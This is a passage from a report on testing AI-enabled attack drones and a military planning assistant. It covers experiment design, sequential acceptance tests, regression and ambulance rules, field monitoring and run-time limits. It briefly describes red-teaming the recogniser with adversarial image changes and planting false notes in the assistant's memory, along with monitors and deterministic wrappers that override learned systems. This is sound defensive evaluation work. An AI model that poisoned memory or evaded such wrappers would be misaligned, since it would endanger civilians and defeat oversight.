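| 1 | High | Open | 80 m | Working |
| 2 | Low | Open | 80 m | Jammed |
| 3 | High | Trees | 80 m | Jammed |
| 4 | Low | Trees | 80 m | Working |
| 5 | High | Open | 200 m | Jammed |
| 6 | Low | Open | 200 m | Working |
| 7 | High | Trees | 200 m | Working |
| 8 | Low | Trees | 200 m | Jammed |

Each setting appears in four flights, and every combination of settings for any three conditions appears exactly once. To measure the effect of trees, the army compares the four flights over trees with the four over open ground. The settings for the other conditions appear equally often in both groups. The army can use the same eight flights to measure the effects of sun, height and jamming. If it flies the plan three times, it can compare 12 flights with 12 for each condition. If it changed one condition at a time instead,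 it could compare only five with five using about the same number of flights.

Testing fewer combinations makes it harder to tell which pair of conditions caused a problem. Low sun and trees are either both present or both absent in flights 1, 4, 5 and 8. In those same flights, height and jamming are either both at their harder setting or both at their easier one. If the drone does unexpectedly badly when low sun and trees coincide, the army needs a few extra flights to rule out the combination of height and jamming as the cause. Even comparing 12 flights with 12 others will reveal only large differences in the success rate, though comparing detection distances may reveal smaller differences.

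Such plans become more valuable as the list of conditions grows. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen flights can cover every pair of settings. This is a cheap way to look for faults that two conditions cause together, although a learned model may also fail because of something that isn't on the list.

### Why a balanced test gives the wrong average

A plan that treats all combinations equally is good for finding faults but bad for estimating how often the drone will fail, because some combinations will be more common in war than others. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes describing the operational design domain as a set of probabilities.

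The tester lists everything that can occur in the domain, such as types of weather, ground and vehicle, and divides each into classes. The tester then gives each class a probability and notes which classes depend on one another, as snow depends on temperature. A program turns this into a complete model of the domain and draws test cases from it at random. The tester should keep dividing the classes until the system fails about equally often throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but reports that even rough models gave better results than balanced combinations.

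The model also leads to a rule for when to stop testing. To estimate a failure rate of about p to within d either way, the number of random test cases must be at least:

(z/d)² × p

For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. If the recogniser wrongly marks about 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and the army wants to measure that rate to within half a percentage point, it needs 1,537 photographs. It can afford those, but not the 154 flights it would need to measure a miss rate of about 10 per cent to within 5 points. The rule is therefore most useful for photographs and simulated trials, and Wiesbrock recommends combining it with simulation.

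An average can also hide an unacceptable result for one group. Wiesbrock describes a hypothetical detector for people on railway tracks that misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people and still roughly meets its overall target. The army should set a separate limit for ambulances, because they are so rare that errors on them would barely affect the average for all civilian vehicles.

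Wiesbrock developed the method for driverless trains, and an army will find some of the probabilities much harder to estimate. It can use weather records to work out how often it snows at the border in January, but it has no records of how often the enemy will hide its tanks under a new kind of netting. If the netting works, the enemy will soon use it all the time. The army could use probabilities for weather and terrain, and test separately against the most effective disguises its own soldiers can invent.

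### Stopping when the answer is clear

Suppose the army wants to buy a drone that succeeds on 90 per cent of flights and reject one that succeeds on 70 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of error in each case. Another of Wiesbrock's formulas gives about 24 flights if the army fixes the number in advance. But if the first six flights all fail, the army can reject the drone without flying the other 18.

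The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To apply it to a drone, the army keeps a score that starts at 1. A good drone succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 70%, so each success multiplies the score by 0.9/0.7, or 9/7, and each miss multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. The army accepts the drone when the score reaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, and rejects it when the score falls to 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

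Nine successes at the start bring the score to 9.6, so the army accepts. Two misses at the start bring it to exactly 1/9, so the army rejects. An officer can take the full rule to the range on a card:

| Misses so far | Accept after this many flights | Reject if the latest miss came by flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | – |
| 1 | 15 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 7 |
| 4 | 31 | 12 |
| 5 | 36 | 18 |
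| 6 | 41 | 23 |

Wald also showed how to estimate the test's average length. On a logarithmic scale, the limits are 2.197 and −2.197, a success adds 0.251, and a miss subtracts 1.099. A good drone therefore gains an average of 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099, or 0.116, per flight. It finishes at the upper limit nine times in ten and at the lower limit once in ten, so its average final score is 0.8 × 2.197, or 1.758. Dividing 1.758 by 0.116 gives about 15 flights. The same calculation gives about 11 for a bad drone.

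Some tests run much longer than the average, and about one good drone in eight would still be undecided after thirty flights. The army can deal with this by agreeing beforehand to stop at thirty and accept the drone if it has missed no more than five times. An exact calculation then gives a 9 per cent risk of rejecting a good drone and an 11 per cent risk of accepting a bad one. The average length is about 16 flights for a good drone and 13 for a bad one. (Wald's estimates are slightly low because the score usually overshoots the limit.)

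If the army first uses eight flights for the designed experiment, it has 22 left. Stopping after those 22 flights and accepting up to three misses would raise the risk of rejecting a good drone to 16 per cent. That extra risk may well be worth taking to find a fault early enough to repair it.

Stopping early has drawbacks. Nine flights without a failure justify choosing a success rate of 90 per cent over one of 70 per cent, but by the zero-failure rule the failure rate could still be as high as 28 per cent. A drone that succeeds 80 per cent of the time falls between the two standards and could pass or fail. Testers should also draw the flight conditions at random, because if they fly all the easy ones first, the drone may pass before it has flown near any trees.

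Robotics researchers have recently adapted such tests to learned systems. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a way to compare two learned robot controllers and stop testing as soon as the evidence allows, within a maximum number of trials. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), tests of this kind cut the number of simulated trials by 25 to 35 per cent, or roughly 500 to 700 trials, and giving partial credit for partly completed tasks could reduce it further.

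Comparing several suppliers is harder. Four drones make six pairs, and if each comparison has a 5 per cent risk of a false result, the risk of at least one false result could be as high as 30 per cent. The simple remedy is to allow each comparison only a sixth of the total acceptable risk, but this takes more flights. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a more efficient procedure that reallocates the acceptable risk among the comparisons as results come in.

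### What a flight is worth

Suppose the two hundred drones cost $20 million. The army thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they are the 70 per cent kind, which would be worthless to it. Good ones would bring benefits of $30 million, or $10 million after paying for them. If the army buys without testing, it gains on average:

0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

With Wald's test, it buys nine out of ten good drones and one out of ten bad ones:

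0.8 × 0.9 × $10 million − 0.2 × 0.1 × $20 million = $6.8 million

The test is therefore worth up to $2.8 million, or about $195,000 for each of the 14.4 flights it takes on average. Even if a flight cost $20,000 in range time, crews and broken drones, the test would cost only about $288,000 on average. Extra flights are worth less. A perfect test would be worth $4 million, so all further flights together could add at most $1.2 million.

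The value of the test depends strongly on how doubtful the army was to begin with:

| Chance that the drones are worthless | Best result without a test | Result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $8.5 million | $8.45 million | None |
| 1 in 5 | $4 million | $6.8 million | $2.8 million |
| 1 in 3 | $0 | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| 1 in 2 | $0 (do not buy) | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

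Testing is worth most when the army cannot decide whether to field the drones. When it is already almost sure that they are good, using this test is slightly worse than not testing, because the army would lose more by rejecting good drones than it would save by catching bad ones. It would then need a test that rejects fewer good drones.

The value of the flights also depends on the size of the order. In a $200 million purchase with the same odds, the same flights would be worth $28 million. A large force can therefore justify far more testing than a small one, although both need the same number of flights to reach the same confidence.

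Delay reduces the value of a test. If good drones would bring their $30 million of benefits over five years, they bring $500,000 a month. A month of testing costs $360,000 on average (0.8 × 0.9 × $500,000), because only good drones that pass bring any benefit. The test would still be worthwhile if it took seven months. But in a war the drones might bring all those benefits within a year and then be obsolete. Delay would then cost $1.8 million a month, and the test would have to finish in under seven weeks. A two-week range test easily meets that limit. An army that cannot wait could buy twenty drones at once and test them while the factory prepares the rest.

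Harm to civilians does not belong in this calculation. The people on a wrongly marked bus get none of the army's savings, and those savings could not compensate them. The calculation would also justify less testing for a smaller purchase. If the army bought two drones for $200,000, the whole test would be worth only $28,000, or less than $2,000 a flight, yet either drone could still lead to an attack on a bus. A state bound by Article 36 must also review a cheap weapon as well as an expensive one. The army should first pay for whatever evidence the lawyers need and the tests of its limit on wrong marks, then use the calculation to decide how many more flights to buy.

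### Who flies, and against what

Even the smallest live test should include ordinary soldiers, jamming and decoys. Suppose the recogniser marks 90 per cent of tanks, the video link survives jamming 80 per cent of the time, and the operator responds correctly to 85 per cent of the marks. If these rates are independent, the whole system works only 61 per cent of the time, while a supplier's pilot test on a quiet range would show close to 90 per cent.

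The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program plans to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones and chooses them in competitions called Gauntlets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that about 100 military personnel flew in the first Gauntlet, in February 2026, after only two hours' training on the drones. They had to find and attack a stationary target up to ten kilometres away, then hunt for targets in an urban area. They rated each drone's usability, while separate evaluators scored accuracy, setup time and time to find the target.

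According to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, the 25 companies flew roughly 800 sorties, or about 32 each, which is close to the small army's thirty. Six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 72.9 points. The scores also covered production capacity, but one lucky hit in 32 flights raises a company's success rate by about 3 percentage points, so the order of those six may not mean much.

Only 24 per cent of the drones in the first Gauntlet reached ten kilometres, according to officials quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. In the second, late in the summer, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15. The drones had probably improved, but so had the training. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes the plan for the second event, which included four days of training and scenarios written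 by soldiers. The published figures do not separate the effect of better drones from that of better training. A small army could do so by giving half its operators two hours of training and the other half four days. It should also use many operators, because the results of thirty flights by one gifted conscript would mostly reflect that person's skill.

Trained experts can also be poor substitutes for ordinary users because they may trust the software less. The Federation of American Scientists cites DARPA's air-combat programme, in which expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A tired conscript may make the opposite mistake and accept every target the software marks. Testers can discover this only if some of those targets are wrong, so they need decoys. If every vehicle on the range is a tank, an operator who always presses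 "yes" gets a perfect score. Adding a few plywood tanks, a tractor and a borrowed bus would show how often he checks before pressing "yes".

Jamming is easy to leave out of a test because it needs equipment and permission. The first Gauntlet did not test resistance to counter-drone defences, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. DroneXL (2026) reported plans to add jamming and the loss of satellite navigation to the second. A Ukrainian company, Phantom Defense, built the second event's counter-drone environment, according to Mukhina (2026). XTEND Reality, which was not among the first event's winners, came third in one of the second event's two contests. Either better drones or the different conditions could explain this result, but a buyer should be wary of any ranking from a test in which nobody tries to stop the drones.

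The supplier may not have tested against jamming either. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms cannot get access to test areas with realistic field conditions. If jamming makes a drone fail on one flight in five, the army has a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in five jammed flights and an 89 per cent chance in ten. The eight-flight plan includes four flights with jammed navigation, so flying it twice would give the army eight jammed flights.

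### What AI makes cheaper

AI has made much of the desk work cheaper. An officer can describe a test in ordinary language, and an AI model can write the program that feeds 2,000 photographs to the recogniser, compares the answers with the labels and lists the failures by condition. This helps a small army more than a large one, because the small army may have had no programmer. The officer should still check the program by making a few deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the labels on ten photographs. If the program doesn't list those photographs as failures, something is wrong with the test.

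AI can also write scenarios for the simulator and produce pictures of tanks in snow, smoke or unfamiliar camouflage. It can attack the recogniser by trying thousands of small changes to a picture and building on those that lower its score. For the planning assistant, it could plant false reports in the notes and check whether the next day's plan changes. A person can then examine the twenty worst failures. But a model that invents scenarios may have the same blind spots as the model under test, particularly if both learned from similar pictures, so it is still worth running tests using conscripts with plywood.

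Small armies could also rarely afford formal verification. This means proving mathematically that a program obeys a precise rule in every case the rule covers, instead of trying examples. The Department of Defense cautioned in 2025 that it requires specialised expertise and expensive tools. AI can now write many of these proofs, and a separate program checks every step, so the army does not have to trust the AI. The army could ask for a proof that the software around the recogniser never sends an attack command without the operator's approval, or that a run-time limit always blocks the warhead outside a set area. Someone must still check that the rule is the right one, because a proof about the set area does not help if an officer has typed in the wrong coordinates.

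Such a proof cannot show that the recogniser can tell a tank from a bus, because nobody can write a precise rule for what a tank looks like in a picture. AI also does not make range days, borrowed vehicles or captured jammers cheaper, and a simulated operator's behaviour is weak evidence of how a frightened young soldier will respond to a box on a screen. If AI saves the army a programmer's salary, the money is probably best spent on more test flights.

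## How can a system that changes after fielding stay tested?

The thirty flights tested one version of the drone against one enemy during one fortnight. Within months the supplier will offer a new version and the enemy will have changed its camouflage. The army cannot afford thirty more flights every time, so it has to work out which results still apply after each change and repeat only the tests whose results don't.

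### Which changes spoil which evidence

A frozen model's test results remain valid as long as the rest of the drone and the conditions of use also stay the same. Technicians can easily check that the model hasn't changed by using a short program to compute a code, called a hash, from the model's file. Altering even one parameter produces a different hash. Comparing the hashes on all two hundred drones with the one from the tested drone might take an afternoon. However, checking the drones can't detect changes in the conditions of use, such as the enemy buying new netting.

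Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the services to monitor for changes in a weapon's design or operating environment that call for more testing. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ so much that they fall outside the original approval. The same applies to its missions, environment, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, all of which can change while the software stays the same.

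Retraining the model makes most of the evidence about recognition out of date, but tests of the airframe, battery and radio link still count. Tests of the operators count for less, because crews who have learned to distrust version 1 in shadow may not know where version 2 goes wrong.

With online learning, test results from one drone soon become weak evidence about another. The forgetting that the Department of Defense warns of can affect how a system handles rare but very important situations that don't occur in everyday use. For example, a drone that spends the summer over empty fields might lose its ability to recognise an ambulance.

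Once the planning assistant starts keeping notes, tests run with an empty memory are no longer good evidence of how it will behave, even though nobody has declared a change.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New camera, same model | Battery and radio link | Photographs from the new camera, then a few flights |
| New enemy camouflage | Results for vehicles without it | Photographs and flights with copies of it |
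| Retrained model | Airframe, battery and radio link | All stored photographs, then a few flights |
| Online learning | Airframe, battery and radio link | Recognition tests on every drone, at regular intervals |
| New notes in the assistant's memory | Results with an empty memory | Planning tasks with the current notes |

### What freezing a model costs

If the army freezes its two hundred recognisers, they stay identical, so one set of test flights counts as evidence for all of them. Engineers can also reproduce a mistake by feeding the same picture to any copy.

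Delays in updating a system do harm when an enemy adapts within weeks, as both sides have done in Ukraine. Suppose a military's drones fly over 100 enemy tanks a week and detect 90 per cent of ordinary ones, but only 45 per cent of those under a new kind of netting. The enemy covers a tenth of its tanks in the first week, two tenths in the second, and so on. The drones then miss 4.5 more tanks than usual in the first week and 9 more in the second. In total, the netting saves 27 tanks from detection if a new version of the system arrives after three weeks, and about 95 if it takes six.

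The Department of Defense argues that trustworthy systems that learn in use could have significant advantages in such a contest over static ones, which react predictably to the enemy. It also counts the failure to use this kind of learning as a risk. But trustworthiness would be hard to establish, because the army would have to do it again for every drone as the drone learned. A small army can get much of the benefit from frequent releases of a frozen model, which the supplier retrains on last month's pictures and the army tests before any drone carries it. In the example, cutting the delay from six weeks to three would prevent more than two thirds of the extra misses.

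Richard and colleagues describe a compromise for agents that freezes the parts that act and lets other parts adapt. The planning assistant could keep updating its notes on enemy positions while the part that sends requests to drone crews stayed fixed. Bad notes could still lead to a bad plan, but the assistant could not gain new ways to act on it.

### Thirty corrections and twelve new errors

The army keeps 500 recorded scenes with the right answer attached to each. When version 2 of the recogniser arrives, a regression test runs both versions on all of them:

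| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 428 | 12 |
| Version 1 wrong | 30 | 30 |

Version 2 corrects 30 errors and makes 12 new ones, raising accuracy from 88 per cent to 91.6 per cent. This gain is unlikely to be luck. Only the 42 scenes on which the versions disagree help show which is better, and if the two were equally good, version 2 would be right on 30 or more of those scenes in only about one test in 250.

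But suppose 20 of the scenes show ambulances. Version 1 marked none of them as targets, and all 12 of the new errors are ambulances that version 2 marks as targets. The supplier can still truthfully advertise an improvement, even though version 2 wrongly marks 60 per cent of the ambulances.

To catch this, the acceptance rule needs a separate condition for protected vehicles. Version 2 can be released only if it does at least as well as version 1 overall and marks no ambulance or bus that version 1 left unmarked.

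The rule works only if the test includes enough ambulances. A version that wrongly marks one ambulance in twenty has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 scenes without an error. With 59 scenes, that chance falls to 5 per cent. An army can photograph its own ambulances from every side in a morning, though it should also collect pictures of the types that the enemy and local hospitals use.

Forbidding every kind of new error would be a mistake, because the army would then reject nearly every improvement. Even a good update might fail on one in a hundred of the scenes that version 1 got right, which would give it only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through all 440 without a new error. For ordinary tanks, a limit on the total number of misses is enough.

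Suppliers can also pass a test by chance if they try enough times. If a supplier submitted ten inadequate versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed. The army should therefore limit the number of attempts or use new ambulance pictures for each. It can tell the supplier how many errors of each kind the system made without handing over the pictures.

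Testers need to run each task several times, because the planning assistant can produce different plans from the same request. Richard and colleagues warn that a good overall success rate can hide severe instability on particular tasks. An assistant that succeeds 80 per cent of the time may fail every request involving a river crossing, or it may fail one time in five on any request. Staff could avoid using it for river crossings, but they could not avoid random failures this way.

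### Deciding in advance what needs a new test

Somebody has to notice a change before anyone can test it, and American guidance on buying software is weak on this point. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), a Purdue University study, follows an imaginary programme through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The programme is for an AI system that combines camera, radar and intelligence data to recommend targets. For comparison, the study does the same for a conventional flight-planning program.

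Lugo and Davis judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support on five concerns. They found explicit support for testing, but only partial support for data, cybersecurity, human oversight and management after fielding. The guidance had no clear triggers for detecting drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) or for retraining and reauthorising a model. A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 supports contract terms on monitoring and rollback, but sets no limit on how far performance may fall before someone must retrain the model. Lugo and Davis fear that officials will therefore treat a substantially changed model as a routine software update. The same guidance was adequate for the flight planner, whose rules change only when a programmer edits them.

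One person made all the judgements, and the study examined documents, not what real programmes do. It also left out Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101. The directive's duty to monitor would fill part of the gap, and in the manual the Department of Defense requires operational testing to keep pace with new versions of a model and to continue in service. The study's documents date from November 2025 or earlier, before the Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Even so, a general duty to monitor does not replace a specific event or threshold that triggers a new test.

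A small army could list its triggers for retesting on one page. They might include a new hash, a replacement camera or processor, the first snow, two crew reports of the same unfamiliar disguise, and a bad monitoring result. The page would also list the tests to repeat for each trigger and the officer who orders them.

Some changes are predictable enough for the army to approve them in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration can do this for medical devices under a 2022 law. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Richard and colleagues suggest such plans for military agents, though only in passing.

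For the drone, the plan might let the supplier retrain the recogniser on new pictures of the three approved vehicle types. The retrained version would have to pass the regression test, the ambulance rule and five flights, and a major could then release it the same day. Adding a fourth vehicle type or lowering the confidence level at which a box appears would still need full approval.

The medical model has two weaknesses for an army. Manufacturers run the tests in their own plans, but the army should run them itself. An enemy, unlike a tumour, may also change its appearance to avoid detection, so a military plan needs a regular supply of new test pictures. The army should also compare each version with the one it originally approved. If it compared each version only with the last and allowed a loss of one point each time, twelve monthly updates could add up to a loss of 12 points.

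### From ten drones to two hundred

A new version that passes its tests can go to ten drones first. Suppose it has a fault that appears on one flight in a hundred, and each drone flies once a day. In a week, ten drones would make 70 flights and have an even chance of showing the fault at least once, while two hundred drones would show it about 14 times. Starting with ten limits the harm, but a first week without faults is weak evidence that the new version is safe.

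If the ten drones running the new version all go to the best crew in the quietest sector, the results will make that version look better than it is. Choosing the ten at random from several units, and leaving the old version on the other drones in those units, gives a fairer comparison.

The army also needs to be able to return to an earlier version, which testers call rollback. If a technician takes ten minutes to reinstall version 1 on a drone, doing all two hundred takes one person about 33 hours, or ten people less than four. The army should rehearse rollback, because version 1 may not work with a radio or display that has changed since. It also needs a record of which model, settings and other software ran together. Lugo and Davis found that the buying guidance did not clearly require this record, and without it a programme may be unable to return confidently to a version known to work.

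Going back to an earlier version does not always help. If the supplier made version 2 because version 1 could not see through the new netting, going back to version 1 brings that problem back. To roll back the planning assistant, the army has to restore its memory as well as its software, which discards any useful notes saved since the last backup. A false note may also have spread to other agents by then, and Richard and colleagues describe current systems as poor at correcting every copy.

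### Monitoring when nobody knows the right answer

On the range, the army knows where every tank is. At the front it usually doesn't, so it cannot simply count the recogniser's errors.

Software can track how many vehicles the recogniser marks per flight, how confident it is and how often operators reject a mark. A sudden change in any of these is worth investigating, but none of them measures accuracy. The number of marks may fall because the recogniser is missing tanks under netting, or because the enemy has moved its tanks elsewhere. Richard and colleagues point out that operators approve more recommendations when a system becomes more reliable. But a fall in rejections from 15 per cent to 5 could also mean that approval has become a habit and operators have stopped checking.

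The army could pay analysts to check a random sample of recordings each week. With the recogniser's boxes removed, they would label fifty enemy vehicles, then count how many the recogniser had missed. Suppose it missed 10 per cent in testing, and the army investigates whenever it misses ten or more of the fifty. If the miss rate hasn't changed, there will be a false alarm about once in 41 weeks. If it has doubled to 20 per cent, each week's sample has a 56 per cent chance of raising the alarm, so the army finds out in about two weeks on average.

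Analysts watching the same video as the recogniser will overlook some of the same hidden tanks. For a stronger check, the army can park two of its own vehicles well behind the front, under copies of the enemy's latest camouflage, and send unarmed drones over them every week. Because it knows exactly where those vehicles are, it can tell when the recogniser misses them. Recordings are also lost when a drone crashes or blows up, unless it has already transmitted the video.

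Comparing each week only with recent weeks can hide a slow decline. If the recogniser's miss rate climbs by one point a week, each week is only 2.5 points worse than the average of the previous four. After twenty weeks the miss rate is 20 points higher, but no single week has looked alarming. Comparing each week with the fixed figure from the original tests would have revealed the decline within a couple of months.

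For an agent, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system with the memory it had when it passed its tests. Staff periodically give the same real requests to the twin and to the version in service and compare the plans. They first need to know how often the twin's own plans differ when it gets the same request twice. If they differ materially on one request in ten, five or more differences between the twin and the version in service in twenty requests would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

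A difference between the plans doesn't show which is better, because the assistant in service may be relying on a note about a bridge that the enemy has since destroyed. To find the cause of the difference, engineers can remove or alter one note at a time and rerun the request. This is much easier if the assistant labels each note with its source and time, and with whether it observed the fact or inferred it. According to Richard and colleagues, deployed systems rarely keep such labels.

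### What a simple limit can stop

Monitoring finds a fault after it has occurred, but a run-time limit can prevent some of the harm. This separate, simpler mechanism blocks or overrides the learned part when the system leaves set bounds. The Department of Defense calls it a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to intervene.

Suppose an armed version of the drone must stay inside a rectangle on the map. Several times a second, a small program compares the drone's position with the boundary. If the drone gets too close, the program disarms the warhead and takes over the steering. If the position may be wrong by 30 metres, and the drone can travel 10 metres between checks and needs 60 metres to turn, the program must act at least 100 metres before the boundary.

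Engineers can test such a program thoroughly because it has few inputs and clear rules. It also works the same way however the recogniser reached its answer. Tests of the limit therefore remain valid when the supplier retrains the model or the model learns in use, as long as the limit and its connections to the drone stay the same. All other evidence about the drone's attacks goes out of date more easily, so run-time limits are particularly good value for a small army.

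Limits suit hazards that a sensor can measure and an officer can express as a number. A limit can keep the drone below a maximum speed, arm the warhead only between 14:00 and 14:20, or allow one attack per flight. Such limits can help enforce the directive's requirement that a weapon finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. For the planning assistant, the limit is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and rejects any that the army has forbidden.

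However, the limit depends on accurate measurements. An enemy who sends false navigation signals can make the drone appear to be inside the rectangle when it is over a village. The program needs a second source of position, and should disarm the warhead when the two disagree. The response can also be dangerous. A team analysing the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network found that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human "may not be so safe". The Department of Defense also says that a safe boundary with many dimensions is a significant challenge to define.

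No limit of this kind can separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. Position, speed and time do not show whether a vehicle is an ambulance, whether a tank's crew is surrendering or whether a bus is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren. The law also requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and nobody can reduce that judgement to a boundary on a map. A list of protected places helps with hospitals if someone keeps it up to date, but not with ambulances, because they move.

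The army could add a second recogniser that blocks attacks on anything resembling an ambulance. But this would be another learned model, with the same testing problems. If the first recogniser wrongly marks one ambulance in fifty as a target and the second misses one in ten, the pair would wrongly target one ambulance in 500 if their errors were independent. If both fail on the same blurred pictures, the rate could stay close to one in fifty.

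### Evidence with an expiry date

Some evidence can come only from using a system, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that officials must keep making. They propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making named people responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They leave open how much change should lead officials to retest a system, roll it back or retire it. Many of the methods they discuss come from preliminary papers and have not been validated in military command.

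A small army can set rough expiry dates for its test results based on how quickly the relevant conditions change. Results for the airframe might stay valid for years. Camouflage results might not last as long. Suppose the enemy introduces new camouflage at random times, about once every six weeks on average. The chance that none has appeared since the last test is 72 per cent after two weeks, 51 per cent after four and 37 per cent after six. An army that wants at least an even chance that its camouflage results still apply has to retest every four weeks. Other results could expire after a particular event, such as the fitting of a new camera or the first snow.

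When the camouflage results expire, crews could still use the drone to search, but would have to confirm each target from a second source before an attack. This restriction is better than a rule grounding every drone, which would be unrealistic in a war and which commanders would soon ignore. The officer responsible for the uncertainty could extend the expiry date in writing, with a reason. That officer also needs the authority to restrict the drones and the money to retest them, or they would be blamed for failures they had no means to prevent.

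### Does monitoring become an excuse?

People who want to skip a test can use a promise to monitor the system in service as an excuse. This worry is realistic, since the Pentagon's 2026 strategy already proposes replacing long trials with field experiments and quick feedback from users.

An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, goes further and calls for removing the requirement in Directive 3000.09 to test software after every modification. It argues that this testing cancels out the advantages of machine learning, and that a split second can decide a battle. Delays do lead to deaths, but the article does not show that every test causes a long delay. The regression test on 500 scenes could run overnight, so dropping it would save hours and might put version 2 over the front with its 12 ambulance errors.

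In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense makes the better argument for testing after fielding, which is that some faults are too rare to find beforehand. But thirty test flights have a 96 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in ten flights. If the army skipped them and fielded two hundred drones, the fault would occur about twenty times on the first day, even if each drone flew only once. When thirty flights would probably find a fault, monitoring is no reason to leave it for the crews to discover, or for the people on the ground, who never agreed to take part in a test.

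An army can also easily promise monitoring and then drop it. In the Gulf War, for example, American commanders left Patriot's data recorders disconnected. An army that postpones a test should therefore write down the test, the harm an undetected fault could do in the meantime, who will run the test and by when. It should set aside the analysts and the money before the first drone leaves the depot. If the weekly check of recordings stops for a month, the drones should automatically lose their permission to support attacks until the checks resume.

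## Can evidence from combat, allies or suppliers replace a military's own tests?

A small army is rarely the first to fly a drone. Suppose the supplier advertises its drone as "combat-proven" and has a thick file of its own trials, and an ally has flown the drone 200 times on a desert range without a miss. These records cover far more flights than the army could pay for, so an officer might reasonably ask why the army should fly thirty more.

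The difficulty with all of this evidence is that it comes from another place, another crew or another version of the software. The army wants to know how its own drones will perform on its own border. Battery life will be much the same in any country with similar temperatures. The miss rate depends on the ground, the light, camouflage, jamming and the crew, and for a learned recogniser nobody has a complete list of what matters. The army also has to ask who chose the trials and who counted the misses:

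| | Combat reports | An ally's tests | The supplier's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A real enemy, on a different front | The ally's ground and weather | Whatever the supplier chose |
| Version | May change every few weeks | Usually fixed, but perhaps old | Known to the supplier |
| Who chose the targets | Crews and commanders | The ally's testers | The supplier |
| Misses | Many go unrecorded | Normally on record | On record, but perhaps not in the buyer's file |

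### How Ukraine tests drones at the front

Ukraine set up Brave1 in 2023 to connect weapon makers with troops. It awards grants, arranges trials and runs an online market for military equipment. Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study that graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, reports that Brave1 has 800 active manufacturers and more than 3,000 products. Over 1,500 military units can buy directly from manufacturers, and orders reach the front in about a week on average. The units review what they bought, and manufacturers can send an improved version within days. Units also earn points for verified combat results and spend them on more equipment.

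AI is a growing part of this market. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones, and troops could choose from 46 AI products on the Brave1 market.

Foreign companies can take part through Test in Ukraine, a scheme Brave1 announced in July 2025. Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons* describes the original offer, in which a company sends its product, trains the users online and waits for their reports. According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, a company can also run trials on site, or let Brave1 run them and receive a structured report. UNN's *Western arms manufacturers are lining up to test their technologies* reports that by May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens of systems were in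 testing.

Ukraine still tests systems on ranges, even though it can try them in combat. After fifty teams had tried out their ground robots, Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, called range testing "a crucial stage before deployment to the front" in Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms*.

In September 2026, seven companies took part in a range test of AI-guided drones, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle twice in at most three attempts. Six passed, and the testers recommended their products for purchase.

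Three attempts cannot show that any one drone is reliable. If a drone's chance of a hit is p, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance. The results are stronger evidence about the group. If all seven drones hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be one in 16. Ukraine therefore has some reason to think the technology works, but a foreign buyer of one of the six models has learned very little about that model.

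### The flights that nobody counts

Combat can reveal faults that tests on a range would miss, because systems are used far more often in combat. Ukraine struck 820,000 targets with drones in 2025, according to Columbia SIPA. A model used in 1 per cent of those strikes would have been used 8,200 times, enough for a fault that occurs once in a thousand strikes to appear about eight times. Real enemies also jam and hide better than conscripts playing the enemy in a test.

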